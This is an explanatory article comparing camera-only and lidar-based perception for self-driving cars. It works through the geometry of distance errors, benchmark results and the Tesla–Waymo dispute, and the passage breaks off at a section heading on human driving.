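# Camera-only and lidar-based perception for self-driving cars, and the role of ground truth in judging them

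## What the sensors record and what the car must work out from them

A self-driving car's computer steers, accelerates and brakes using data from sensors that measure the road around the car. Developers disagree about which sensors the car needs. Tesla uses camera-only perception, which means working out the positions and kinds of surrounding objects from camera images, without lidar or radar. Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, fits its cars with cameras, radar and lidar. It combines their data into one estimate of the scene, a method called sensor fusion.

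### What each sensor puts out

A camera produces an image, a grid of pixels that each record the brightness and colour of the light arriving from one direction. It is therefore the sensor for painted or lit signals such as road signs and traffic lights. Pixels don't record distance, so software has to infer it from clues such as an object's apparent size or its shift between two pictures. A camera is also passive, meaning that it depends on whatever light reaches it. Tesla warns in *About Autopilot*, a page of the Model Y owner's manual, that Autopilot features may not work as intended in heavy rain or snow, on poorly lit roads at night, or when direct sun or oncoming headlights interfere with the cameras.

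A lidar produces a point cloud, which is a set of three-dimensional positions, one for each spot where a laser pulse bounced off something. It measures distance directly, and because it supplies its own light, it works equally well by day and night. Its points show the shape of a traffic light but not whether the light is red or green. Thick dust can also block its view. Miller recounts in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that in a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, dust from the vehicle in front hid the road from both camera and lidar, while radar still detected metal obstacles.

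Radar measures distance with radio waves, as lidar does with light. It also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, from the change in the frequency of the returning wave (the Doppler effect). Radio waves pass through fog, rain and snow better than light does, but ordinary radar gives a much coarser picture than lidar. Waymo uses a finer kind, imaging radar, which also measures an object's size.

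### From measurements to a scene

Before the car can choose a path, its software has to turn these measurements into a description of the street: what objects are present, the position, size, orientation and speed of each, and which space is free. Each item affects what the car should do next. For example, the car must allow for the possibility that a pedestrian at the kerb could step out, which it need not do for a letterbox, and a small difference in a van's width can determine whether there is room to pass.

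Scale AI, a company that sells labelled driving data, tested how much of this description people can recover from video alone. Its labellers drew three-dimensional boxes around road users in recordings from a car with both cameras and lidar, once using only the video and once using the lidar points as well. The direction of the video-only boxes differed from that of the boxes drawn with lidar by 10.8 degrees on average, and the error was larger at night than by day. A car that plans its path around such a box may scrape a corner of another vehicle that sticks out further than the software estimated. The test dates from about 2019 and measured human labellers, so it shows how hard the task is but is weak evidence of how well a current neural network performs it.

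The car must work out which space is free separately from recognising objects, because the road can contain things that fit no category, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. Tesla does this with an occupancy network, a neural network that estimates from the camera images which parts of the surrounding space are solid, whatever object fills them.

Many developers keep perception as a separate stage, followed by predicting how others will move, planning a path and acting on it. Tesla and some newer firms instead train "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. These networks do not have to produce a list of objects, but whether they steer safely still depends on the same facts about the street.

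### Missed pedestrians and phantom pedestrians

In one scene from Scale AI's recordings, a person in dark clothes rides an e-scooter on a dark street, between a pole and some roadside bushes. Labellers who had only the video missed the rider, but those who looked at the lidar points did not.

If a car's software did the same, the result would be a missed object, meaning a real object that the system did not report or reported too far from its true place to count. The car would hold its speed, and if the rider swung out in front of it, it would brake late or not at all. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels more than 13 metres every second.

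If the software reports a rider in the shadows when only the wind is moving the bushes, that is a false alarm, and the car brakes hard for nothing. This endangers the people behind, who have no reason to expect a car to stop on an empty street. A single false alarm often causes only a jolt, but a car that produces them every few minutes is unusable. Green Car Reports noted that, by some accounts, complaints to the US road-safety regulator about such "phantom braking" rose sharply after Tesla stopped fitting radar. Complaints are a rough measure of how often it happens, since publicity can raise them too.

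Developers can trade one failure for the other. A detector typically gives each possible object a confidence score, and developers choose the score above which the car reacts. If they lower that threshold, the car reacts to more real riders but also to more shadows. Reducing both failures at once takes better software or more information from the sensors.

### Who is there to repair the error

How much a missed object matters depends on whether anyone is watching the road. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, has six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver remains fully responsible, according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, it needs no human driver within a limited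 service area, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

Level 2 is supervised driver assistance. Tesla's FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, is a Level 2 system. It attempts the whole trip, including junctions and roundabouts, but Tesla tells owners in *About Self-Driving* that none of its features make the car fully autonomous. Full autonomy, meaning driving with no person responsible for watching the road, begins at Level 4, where Waymo's taxis operate.

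The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how skilled the system is. Under SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a person who stops watching the road while the system is engaged is still the driver. By the same logic, a Level 2 system that almost never makes mistakes remains Level 2 until its maker takes responsibility for the remaining ones.

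Some invented figures show how much a supervising driver can contribute to safety. Suppose the software misses one in every 1,000 pedestrians who cross the car's path, and an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100 misses by braking or steering, which engineers call a takeover. The software and driver together then miss one pedestrian in 100,000. Without the driver, the same software would miss one in 1,000, which is 100 times as many. At night the driver would catch fewer than 99 of every 100 misses, because darkness that hides a pedestrian from the cameras also hides the pedestrian from the driver.

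Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) includes Musk's statement that Tesla employees move stuck cars remotely. This helps once a car has stopped, but remote staff cannot make up for the software missing a pedestrian, because nothing then prompts the car to stop or call anyone.

### The two sets of sensors

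Until 2021 a new Tesla had eight exterior cameras, a forward-facing radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors, which measure distances of a few metres by timing echoes and were used mainly for parking. Tesla removed the radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. Musk's main argument for removing it was that radar data degraded the cameras' results when the two disagreed. Tesla began removing the ultrasonic sensors in October 2022, and cars without them at first shipped without automatic parking (Electrek, *Tesla announces it’s moving away from ultrasonic sensors*, 2022).

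The *Cameras* page of Tesla's Model Y manual lists the current exterior cameras: two behind the windscreen, one in each door pillar, one on each front wing, one above the rear number plate and one on the front bumper. A ninth, inside the cabin, monitors the driver.

Waymo has also been removing sensors, though it has kept all three kinds. Its sixth-generation cars have fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth generation, and the system is built around a sharper 17-megapixel sensor. Waymo says the full set of sensors has a range of up to 500 metres.

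| Car | Exterior cameras | Lidars | Radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla before 2021 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Tesla Model Y today | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Waymo, fifth generation (2020) | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 |

Of the two companies' cars, Waymo's carry more cameras. Where rain or dirt limits a camera's view, the Waymo cars' lidar and radar still cover the same area.

### From "doomed" to "aren't enough"

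By the 2010s most developers favoured several kinds of sensor. Carnegie Mellon University's winning car in a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles carried 11 lidars and four radars, and its sensors cost more than $250,000. Tesla broke with that consensus in 2016, and on 22 April 2019, at an event for investors, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that "anyone relying on lidar is doomed". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, argued that the audience had driven there using eyes and a brain, and that people had built roads, signs and signals for human sight. Tesla's equipment was also cheaper, at about $2,000 by Miller's estimate, against perhaps more than $100,000 for the sensors and computers on a Waymo that year.

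In August 2025 Musk went further and argued that extra sensors add danger because lidar and radar may contradict the cameras. He wrote that this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Waymo opened highway service within months, as Briefly pointed out in *Elon Musk once said Waymo's robotaxis can't drive on highways*. By then Tesla had begun its own robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, at first with a safety monitor in each car.

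Waymo gave its fullest replies in August 2026. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, conceded in a talk that cameras are "a very reasonable way to go" for a driver-assistance product, or for roughly matching a human driver. But according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), he objected that each further "nine" of reliability, from 99% to 99.9% and so on, takes about ten times the effort of the one before, and that with weak sensors the safety curve "flattens out way too early". Later that month, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argued that cameras "aren't enough" and that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". Waymo has an obvious interest in rules that reward its long head start, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)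 concluded that its experience makes the argument more credible but does not settle the debate.

The dispute has since turned to animals. In October 2026, Musk said Tesla's robotaxis stop at 11 p.m. mainly because pets are hard to see in the dark, giving the example of "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Within days, he was attacking Waymo's record with animals and promoting a Tesla update meant to detect them at night, as Price reported in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers' as robotaxi rivals clash* (2026).

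### Three questions in one dispute

"Cameras are enough" can mean at least three things, and the two sides often answer different ones.

It can mean that camera-only full autonomy is possible in principle, given the best cameras and computers anyone could build. Human drivers are the usual evidence, and Dolgov accepted them as a "proof of existence" for driving by sight. Because this claim sets no limit on the equipment, it could be true even if no car now on sale is fit to drive itself.

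A stronger claim is that the cameras now on cars are good enough. That depends on the lenses, where they are mounted, and the sensors, which vary with a car's age. Teslas of the hardware generation introduced in 2019 have 1.2-megapixel cameras, and Musk has acknowledged that those cars may never drive unsupervised. Sawyer Merritt, who covers Tesla on X, took the optimistic view in a February 2026 post reprinted by Finviz, writing, "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem." Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, took the opposite view, telling Axios that "the AI can only make sense of what it sees". The kitten is a fair test of the two views. If its fur and the tarmac differ at all in pixel values, better software may learn to find the difference. If they don't, no software can, and the car needs a better camera, more light or another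 kind of sensor. We can't tell from Musk's remark which of these is the case.

In the summer of 2026, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, more or less claimed to have shown that a camera-only car already drives safely enough alone, citing 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". DSHR's Blog (2026) objected that Tesla decides what counts as notable, and that the distance was less than 0.2% of what Waymo had driven without a human driver by March. Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that nobody could compare the two systems statistically, because the companies publish no comparable safety figures.

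Crashes can be counted from the wreckage, but counting the pedestrians a car's cameras missed requires a separate record of the pedestrians who were there. Engineers call this record ground truth, although in practice it is only a better measurement with its own errors. A car with only cameras does not produce such a record as it drives.

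## Measuring distance with lidar and inferring it from images

Much of the record that a camera-only car lacks is distance data. Lidar measures distance, while camera software infers it from other information or assumptions, and the size of its error depends on which ones it uses.

### Timing an echo

A lidar's laser pulse lasts a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the pulse has to travel out and back, so the distance R follows from the time t until the echo arrives and the speed of light c:

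R = c × t / 2

The echo of a lidar pulse from an object 100 metres away arrives about 667 nanoseconds after the pulse is sent. If the measured time is one nanosecond too long, the calculated distance is 15 centimetres too great, whether the object is 10 metres away or 200.

The RoboSense M1P, a car lidar, reports distance in steps of 5 millimetres, according to *Face in the Beam* (2026), a study of how much a car's lidar reveals about people's faces. Each step corresponds to a difference of 33 trillionths of a second in the light's round-trip time. The lidar may still not be able to separate two surfaces that are close together along one beam, because their echoes overlap. Jiang, Holzel and colleagues calculate in *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) that a lidar with 4-nanosecond pulses cannot tell apart two objects whose distances differ by less than 60 centimetres.

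A lidar samples objects more sparsely as distance increases, because its beams leave at fixed angles and spread apart. With 0.1 degrees between beams, neighbouring points are about 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 200. The number of points on an object falls with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 28 points at 100 metres but only about 7 at 200. The M1P has 0.2 degrees between beams, which leaves about 7 points at 100 metres and perhaps 2 at its maximum range of 200. Thin objects return even fewer points. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a test of roadside lidars, found that a bicycle at about 20 metres returned roughly as many points as a car at 40.

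The echoes also get weaker with distance. In *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, Guo (2025) calculates that the strength of the echo relative to the noise, much of which comes from sunlight, falls with the square of the distance. Guo's model accepts an echo only if it is at least five times as strong as the typical noise. A lower threshold would extend the range but add false points. Developers face the same tradeoff when they set a detector's confidence threshold.

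### Four routes from a picture to a distance

Lidar measures distance by timing an echo, whereas camera software infers it from the image using the lens's known focal length. If the focal length f is 2,000 pixels, an object one metre wide covers 20 pixels at 100 metres and 40 pixels at 50 metres. All methods of estimating distance from images build on this scaling.

One route uses two cameras side by side. They see the same point in slightly different places, and the shift between the two images, which engineers call disparity, shrinks as the point moves away. If the cameras are a distance B apart and the point is at distance Z, similar triangles give the disparity d:

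d = f × B / Z, and therefore Z = f × B / d

Suppose the software gets the disparity slightly wrong, by δd. The resulting distance error is δd times the slope of the second formula, which is f × B / d². Replacing d with f × B / Z gives:

δZ ≈ Z² × δd / (f × B)

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, cameras 0.2 metres apart and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance error is about 1.6 metres at 50 metres and 14 metres at 150 metres. Tripling the distance makes the error nine times as large. At 150 metres the disparity between the two images is only 2.7 pixels, so a quarter-pixel error is almost a tenth of it.

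The formula is an approximation. *When 3DGS Meets Narrow Baselines* (2026) sets out the exact one, in which the same disparity error shifts the distance more when it makes an obstacle seem farther away than when it makes it seem closer. In the same example, a disparity a quarter-pixel too large puts the object at 137 metres, and one a quarter-pixel too small puts it at 166.

Doubling the distance between the cameras halves the error in estimated depth. The lorry that recorded TruckDrive, a highway dataset, has a pair about 1.57 metres apart (Ghilotti, Palladin et al., 2026). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a wider gap leaves more of the scene visible to only one camera. Wide pairs are also hard to keep aligned. With a 2,000-pixel focal length, a twist of 0.007 degrees between the cameras shifts the disparity by a quarter of a pixel.

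Software can also estimate distance from a single camera by assuming the object's real height. If the object is H metres tall and covers h pixels, its distance is Z = f × H / h, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.9 metres tall covers 76 pixels at 50 metres. Because Z is proportional to H, assuming a height 10% too large makes the estimated distance 10% too large. The error is 5 metres for a car at 50 metres and 15 metres for a car at 150 metres.

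People's heights vary by much more than 10%. If the software mistakes a child 1.1 metres tall for an adult of 1.7 metres, it will estimate that the child is 46 metres away when the true distance is 30. Vehicles cause the same problem. *MonoPRIO* (2026) shows two objects from a standard set of driving images that cover almost the same area, 7,736 and 7,594 pixels, though one is smaller and closer and the other is larger and farther away.

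A single camera on a moving car can also estimate distance by comparing images taken from different positions. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second, which is 15 times the gap between the two cameras in the example. The method works well for a parked car off to the side. It works worst straight ahead, because the image spreads outwards from the spot the car is heading for, and that spot does not shift. A point 100 metres ahead and one metre to the side of the car's path shifts by only 0.6 pixels over those 3 metres, so a quarter-pixel error makes the distance estimate wrong by about 40 metres. After a full second the shift is more than 8 pixels, but by then the car has travelled 30 metres.

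The calculation also assumes that the object stood still. A lorry that stays the same distance ahead of the car does not change in the image, so the formula would place it infinitely far away. Ghilotti and colleagues identify this as the difficulty in using successive frames, because the motion of objects breaks the match between one frame and the next.

The remaining route is to train a neural network. Developers give it many images with the correct distances for some of the pixels, usually from lidar, and adjust it until its estimates are close to those distances. The network can combine the clues that the other routes use with ones that are hard to put in a formula, such as texture, haze and the place where an object's base meets the road. Developers don't choose which clues it uses. When van Dijk and de Croon altered the images given to one such network in 2019, they found that it relied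 mainly on how high an object sat in the picture rather than on its apparent size.

Training cannot recover distance information that an image lacks. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a blank wall, which could be 1 metre away or 5. The paper tested 11 recent networks that estimate distance from a single image, using 4,406 pictures of everyday scenes. It counted a picture as a failure if the estimates for fewer than half of its pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The best network failed on 7.7% of the pictures. Across all the networks, 78.8% of failures had the shape of the scene right and only the scale wrong.

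Road scenes were easier than many others. MoGe-3, the network with the lowest overall failure rate, failed on only 0.3% of the pictures from KITTI, a standard set of driving images, while many of the hardest pictures showed bare tables. A carmaker also knows its own lenses and how high it has mounted them, which should help its network judge scale. But the test is lenient for driving, since an estimate of 124 metres for a car 100 metres away would pass.

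### How much error a car can afford

At 30 metres a second, or 67 miles an hour, a car covers 15 metres in the half second that its software and brakes might take to respond. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, takes another 64 metres. The car therefore has to react to a stationary obstacle when it is about 80 metres away. On a wet road, braking at 4 metres per second squared, the distance is nearly 130 metres.

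The table compares the errors from the examples above.

| True distance | Lidar, timing off by 1 nanosecond | Two cameras, match off by a quarter-pixel | Known size, guess off by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.15 m | 0.25 m | 2 m |
| 50 m | 0.15 m | 1.6 m | 5 m |
| 100 m | 0.15 m | 6.3 m | 10 m |
| 150 m | 0.15 m | 14 m | 15 m |

At 80 metres, the two-camera error is 4 metres. If a car brakes at the last possible moment and the obstacle is 4 metres closer than calculated, the car hits it at about 27 kilometres an hour. Estimating distance from the obstacle's size gives an 8-metre error, which raises the impact speed to about 38 kilometres an hour.

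A well-designed car starts slowing early, and its distance estimates improve as it gets closer. A car that starts slowing at 150 metres can therefore tolerate an error of 14 metres at that distance, provided it has detected that something is in its lane.

Speed is harder to estimate, because the car has to determine whether the vehicle ahead is moving or stopped. Two distance readings taken a second apart, each with an independent error of 14 metres, can give a closing speed that is wrong by 20 metres a second. Averaging over many frames reduces these random errors. A wrong guess at an object's size makes its distance and closing speed wrong by the same percentage, so the time until impact, which is distance divided by closing speed, is still correct. A camera system can calculate that time directly from how fast the object grows in the image.

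By this arithmetic, cautious driving can compensate for errors of a few per cent more easily than for cases where the software misinterprets the image.

### A toy car and a painted road

A 1:18 scale model car on the road 2.8 metres from a camera looks the same size as the real car at 50 metres. The model is 10.6 centimetres tall, and both cover 76 pixels. Software that recognises a car and assumes a normal size will place the model at 50 metres. Lidar can tell the two apart because its echo returns after 19 nanoseconds from the model and 333 from the real car. Two cameras can also tell them apart, because the disparity between their images is 144 pixels for the model and 8 for the real car. Driving forward one metre also distinguishes them, because the model's image becomes 56% larger and the real car's only 2% larger.

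The painted wall is a harder case because a good painting of a road, seen from the right spot, gives a single camera the same picture as a real road. With two cameras, using the lens and spacing above, a flat wall 40 metres away shifts by 10 pixels everywhere between the two images. A real road would shift by 40 pixels where it is 10 metres away and by almost nothing near the horizon. Lidar measures the wall as a flat upright surface at 40 metres.

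*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested depth-estimating networks on painted surfaces, printed pictures and video screens, photographed with a two-lens camera. A lidar-based depth camera recorded the true distances. Three single-image networks that give distances in metres placed between 49% and 66% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, compared with about 99% for four networks that match two views. Part of the gap was ordinary scale error, because correcting the single-image networks' scale with the true distances raised their results to about 94%.

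Two other networks in the test, DUSt3R and VGGT, use several views but also rely heavily on patterns learned from photographs. They scored 87% and 78%, which Yao and colleagues attribute to a strong bias towards the single-picture reading. A car with many cameras may therefore capture evidence that a wall is flat while its network gives more weight to the painting on it. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) describes 26 more such scenes, including flat patterns that look like holes in a floor, which also fool single-image methods. None of these were driving tests, and painted roads are rare, but pictures on the backs of vans and on roadside screens are common.

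### What hides objects from each sensor

Lidar detects a surface only if enough of the light it sends out comes back. Dark surfaces return less light, and by Guo's formula a surface that reflects one-sixteenth as much light as another can be detected only half as far away in bright sun. Mirror-like surfaces such as polished metal can reflect the pulse in another direction, so no echo arrives. The laser scanner behind one of the datasets that Jiang, Luo and colleagues used got no returns from very shiny surfaces or the sky. A missing echo can therefore mean open space or a shiny object, and software has to distinguish the two.

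In rain and fog, droplets scatter part of the lidar pulse. Some echoes are lost, and others return early from the droplets and look like an object in mid-air. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, 2026) cites tests in which lidar kept 40% of its valid data in heavy rain and 20% in fog, while a two-lens camera kept 70% in both. These figures are weak evidence because the paper reports them second-hand and presents a two-lens camera system itself. Some newer lidars send a continuous beam of changing frequency instead of pulses, which prevents interference from sunlight and often suppresses the echoes from weather. Neither kind of lidar records the colour of a traffic light.

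Cameras also fail in other ways. Direct glare drives pixels to their maximum value, so they record the same white whatever is in front of them. In darkness, random noise can be as large as the difference between a coat and the road behind it. Fog reduces contrast more the farther away an object is, and dirt on the lens hides the same part of every frame. US investigators are currently examining Tesla crashes that happened in glare, fog and dust. Matching two camera views can also fail on glass, because the software may match what lies behind the pane. On a test set of shiny and transparent objects, one of the matching networks that Yao and colleagues tried was off by more than two pixels on 68% of the transparent areas, compared with 13% elsewhere.

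In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) blurred patches of camera images to imitate a dirty or fogged lens and deleted lidar points at random to imitate bad weather. They then ran the same detection software on each sensor alone and measured its mean average precision, a benchmark score from 0 to 100% that falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or places real ones too far from their true position. The camera-only score fell from 35.6% to 20.9% with moderate blurring. The lidar-only score fell from 64.7% to 34.1%, but only under heavy loss of points.

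These drops don't show which sensor works better in a given storm, because the two kinds of damage have no common scale. Deleting points also doesn't simulate the false echoes that fog adds. Kumar and colleagues did not retrain the software on damaged data, which a developer would do.

### Measured errors at highway range

A loaded lorry at 120 kilometres an hour needs 150 to 200 metres to stop, according to Ghilotti and colleagues, but most public driving data has labels only out to about 100 metres. The TruckDrive dataset has three-dimensional labels out to 400 metres, using seven long-range lidars alongside the cameras. Ghilotti and colleagues trained several published networks on it and compared the distances they predicted with a map built from lidar scans. The table gives the average error of three of these networks.

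| True distance | Two cameras (BridgeDepth) | One camera (UniDepthV2) | Five cameras around the lorry (MapAnything) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 m | 2.5 m | 2.7 m | 5.1 m |
| 50–150 m | 8.3 m | 10.6 m | 16.7 m |
| 150–250 m | 20.2 m | 28.4 m | 39.2 m |
| 250–1,000 m | 69.1 m | 102.6 m | 121.2 m |

The second camera made little difference at close range, but it cut the error by more than a quarter at 150 to 250 metres, which is consistent with the geometry.

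The errors are still far above the limit that geometry sets. The lorry's front pair of cameras has a focal length of about 7,350 pixels, so a quarter-pixel mismatch at 200 metres should cause an error of less than a metre. One reason for the gap is that the networks could not handle the full images, so Ghilotti and colleagues shrank them to a third of their width, which triples the error from any given mismatch in pixels. Another is alignment. A twist of 0.015 degrees between the two cameras, the most that the project's quality checks allow, would add nearly 7 metres of error at 200 metres. Even so, an average error of 20 metres at that range corresponds to a mismatch of about two pixels in the shrunken images, which is poor matching. The results therefore reflect 2026 research software on modest computers more than the best that cameras could do. About a tenth of the recordings are in fog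 and another tenth in rain or snow, but the scores pool all conditions, so they don't show how weather affects the distance estimates.

TruckDrive also shows how distance errors affect detection. Up to 50 metres, the camera-only detector Far3D had a mean average precision of 35.5%, compared with 30.1% for a lidar-only detector. Far3D fell to 11.1% at 50 to 150 metres and 0.3% at 150 to 250 metres, while the lidar detector scored 22.3% in both ranges.

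Distant vehicles were still detectable in the images. When detectors only had to draw flat boxes on the image, the best one scored 43.2% on car-sized objects at 150 to 250 metres, against 63.9% for nearby ones. But the camera software could not locate the distant vehicles in 3D. Ghilotti and colleagues attribute this partly to Far3D's depth estimate, which divides the range out to 250 metres into 50 steps of about 5 metres each, because finer steps would have needed too much memory.

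One way around the problem is to measure distances in advance. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (Käppeler, Çiçek et al., 2026) gave a camera-only car a lidar map of the street that other vehicles had recorded on earlier drives. The map improved detection on both datasets tested, most of all in locating objects. It contains only things that don't move, such as kerbs, signs and the road surface, so the software still has to find a pedestrian in the image. The software can then judge the pedestrian's distance against a kerb whose position lidar has already measured.

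## Whether human driving shows that cameras are enough

Human drivers judge distance from sight and experience, much as camera software does, without timing echoes as lidar does, and they rarely crash. Musk used this comparison to argue for camera-only perception in an October 2021 post, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2021) reprinted from a press report. He wrote that "Humans drive with eyes and biological neural nets" and concluded that cameras and silicon neural nets are the only way to a general solution.

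The argument has four premises:

1. People drive using mainly sight.
2. A car's cameras capture at least the information that eyes do.
3. A trained neural network can extract from the images what a brain extracts from sight.
4. Driving as well as people do is good enough.

Musk's wording has changed with Tesla's equipment. In 2020, when Tesla's cars still had radar, he wrote that people drive with "2 cameras on a slow gimbal" (a swivelling mount, here the neck) and are often distracted. *Elon Musk explains why Tesla full self-driving could be 'superhuman'* (Brown) reports that the Tesla in that comparison had eight cameras, radar and sonar. The version quoted in AI Magazine (2025) omits radar and sonar, and in it Musk expects eight cameras and a silicon network to do "dramatically better".

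### What else a driver uses

People don't drive by sight alone, as Miller objects. They hear sirens and screeching tyres, feel the car vibrate or lose its grip, and read other people's intentions from faces and gestures. Gabriel Kreiman, a Harvard professor who studies vision, gives hearing a smaller part. "We use mostly our two eyes to navigate," Kreiman told Dickson (2022), in *Is camera-only the future of self-driving cars?*

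Hearing can't be essential, because deaf people hold ordinary driving licences in the United States and Britain. Feeling the tyres slip matters more, especially on ice, but modern cars already measure slip with the accelerometers and wheel-speed sensors used for stability control. Reading a face takes sight and knowledge of people, so the difficulty there is in the software.

The first premise therefore needs only a small change to include motion sensors, which camera-only cars already carry. None of the other senses measures the distance to a lorry, so Miller's objection is not a reason to fit lidar.

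### Eyes and cameras compared

A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart, and a camera needs roughly 60 pixels per degree to match that. Most US states license drivers whose sight is half as sharp, which corresponds to about 30 pixels per degree. The camera with a 2,000-pixel focal length in the earlier distance examples has 35 pixels per degree, and a 1.2-megapixel image that is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees has about 26. A pedestrian 100 metres away is about one degree tall, so these figures are also the pedestrian's approximate height in pixels.

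The eye sees sharply only where it is pointing. Ten degrees to the side, its sharpness falls to about a fifth, so drivers have to keep moving their eyes and can't look ahead and over a shoulder at once. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres without watching the road. Cameras all around a car record every direction at the same time and don't get tired.

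Eyes and cameras also differ in how they handle bright and dark areas in one scene, such as a pedestrian standing under a low sun. Makers of car image sensors advertise a ratio of about a million to one between the brightest and darkest detail a sensor can capture, which it reaches by combining exposures. Estimates for the eye at a single moment are usually lower. But a dazzled driver, unlike a fixed camera, can lower the sun visor, put on sunglasses or shift position.

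Miller argues that cameras still can't match the eye in the dark, since the eye has separate light-sensitive cells (rods) for dim conditions, but gives no measurements. Rods need up to half an hour of darkness to reach full sensitivity, and headlights and street lamps keep a driver's eyes from fully adapting. The eye's advantage is therefore smaller on a lit street than on an empty country road, and it depends heavily on the camera.

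Dirt is a bigger problem for cameras than for human eyes. Blinking cleans a driver's eyes, which sit well behind the windscreen. A 5-millimetre drop on glass 3 centimetres from a lens spans more than 9 degrees of its view. The same drop 60 centimetres from a driver's face spans half a degree, and one eye can see past a drop that blocks the other. On a Model Y, the wipers clear the glass in front of only two of the eight exterior cameras.

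Position also matters at junctions. A driver can lean forward to see past a parked van, but a camera in the door pillar is fixed. A camera in the front bumper is better placed than either because it reaches the gap first.

The second premise is therefore true of good, clean cameras in daylight, which record more than a driver perceives. It is doubtful for older cameras, and for any camera at night, in glare or obscured by dirt.

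### Finding the information in the image

The third premise claims both that the image contains the information and that a particular network, running on a particular chip, extracts it in time. Developers can partly test the first claim by showing the recording to a person. If the person finds the pedestrian and the network doesn't, the network failed to extract information that was in the image. If the person also fails, as Scale AI's labellers did with the e-scooter rider, the information may be missing, although a network can sometimes find patterns that people overlook.

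Doubts about the network usually concern rare events. Kreiman has never met a moose while driving but expects to have "some idea of what to do", and in 2022 considered human vision far superior to the best algorithms on most visual tasks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* (2021), Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell University, similarly pointed to "unique cases you can't train for". Kreiman expected networks to catch up with human vision, and they have improved a great deal since then. The Chinese carmaker XPeng, for example, now trains its driving network to predict what the cameras will see next as well as what the car should do, which may help it handle scenes that no recording contains.

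The car's computer is a separate limit, as Tesla's older cars show. In 2016 Tesla told buyers that "all Tesla cars being produced now have full self-driving hardware", and it later charged up to $15,000 for the software, according to Electrek (2026). From 2019 to about 2023 it fitted its cars with a computer called Hardware 3 (HW3). Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability; Plans Hardware Upgrades and “Micro-Factories”* (2026) reported that Musk conceded in April 2026 that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD".

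Musk blamed memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, he went further and described the shortfall as something like a hardware defect, affecting about four million cars. Tesla had designed HW3 to have about a third of the bandwidth of its successor, AI4, but the chip achieves only about an eighth. Musk attributed this to an outside supplier's component design, but didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla found the fault. These details and the following calculation come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). Tesla's published figures are 68 gigabytes a second for an HW3 chip and 224 for AI4. An eighth of AI4's figure is 28, about 40% of the published HW3 figure.

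A neural network consists largely of stored numbers called weights, which the chip reads from memory as it processes each set of images. If the chip has to read all the weights 30 times a second, they can take up at most about 0.9 gigabytes at HW3's rate of 28 gigabytes a second, compared with 7.5 gigabytes at AI4's rate. Real chips keep some data close to the processor, which eases this limit, but an HW3 car still has to run a much smaller network than an AI4 car, regardless of how much its cameras record.

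Tesla hasn't settled what HW3 owners will get. In April, Musk spoke of replacing the computer or offering a discounted trade-in. Notebookcheck's *Tesla to retrofit HW3 cars with AI4 computer and cameras* reported that the retrofit would include new cameras. Replacing the cameras doesn't prove that the old ones record too little, since Tesla may just want images that match those it trained the newer network on. In October, Tesla skipped a question about HW3 upgrades on its earnings call while promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars next year, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). By December, Tesla was offering people who had bought FSD a discount on a new car, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026).

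AI4 has done better than HW3, since Tesla uses it to run taxis without a driver. Tesla still plans a version with 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and Electrek asks whether AI4 will eventually meet the same limit as HW3. We can't tell from human driving, because the analogy was as sound in 2016 as it is now, and Tesla couldn't learn from it how much memory bandwidth its cars would need.

### How good human driving is

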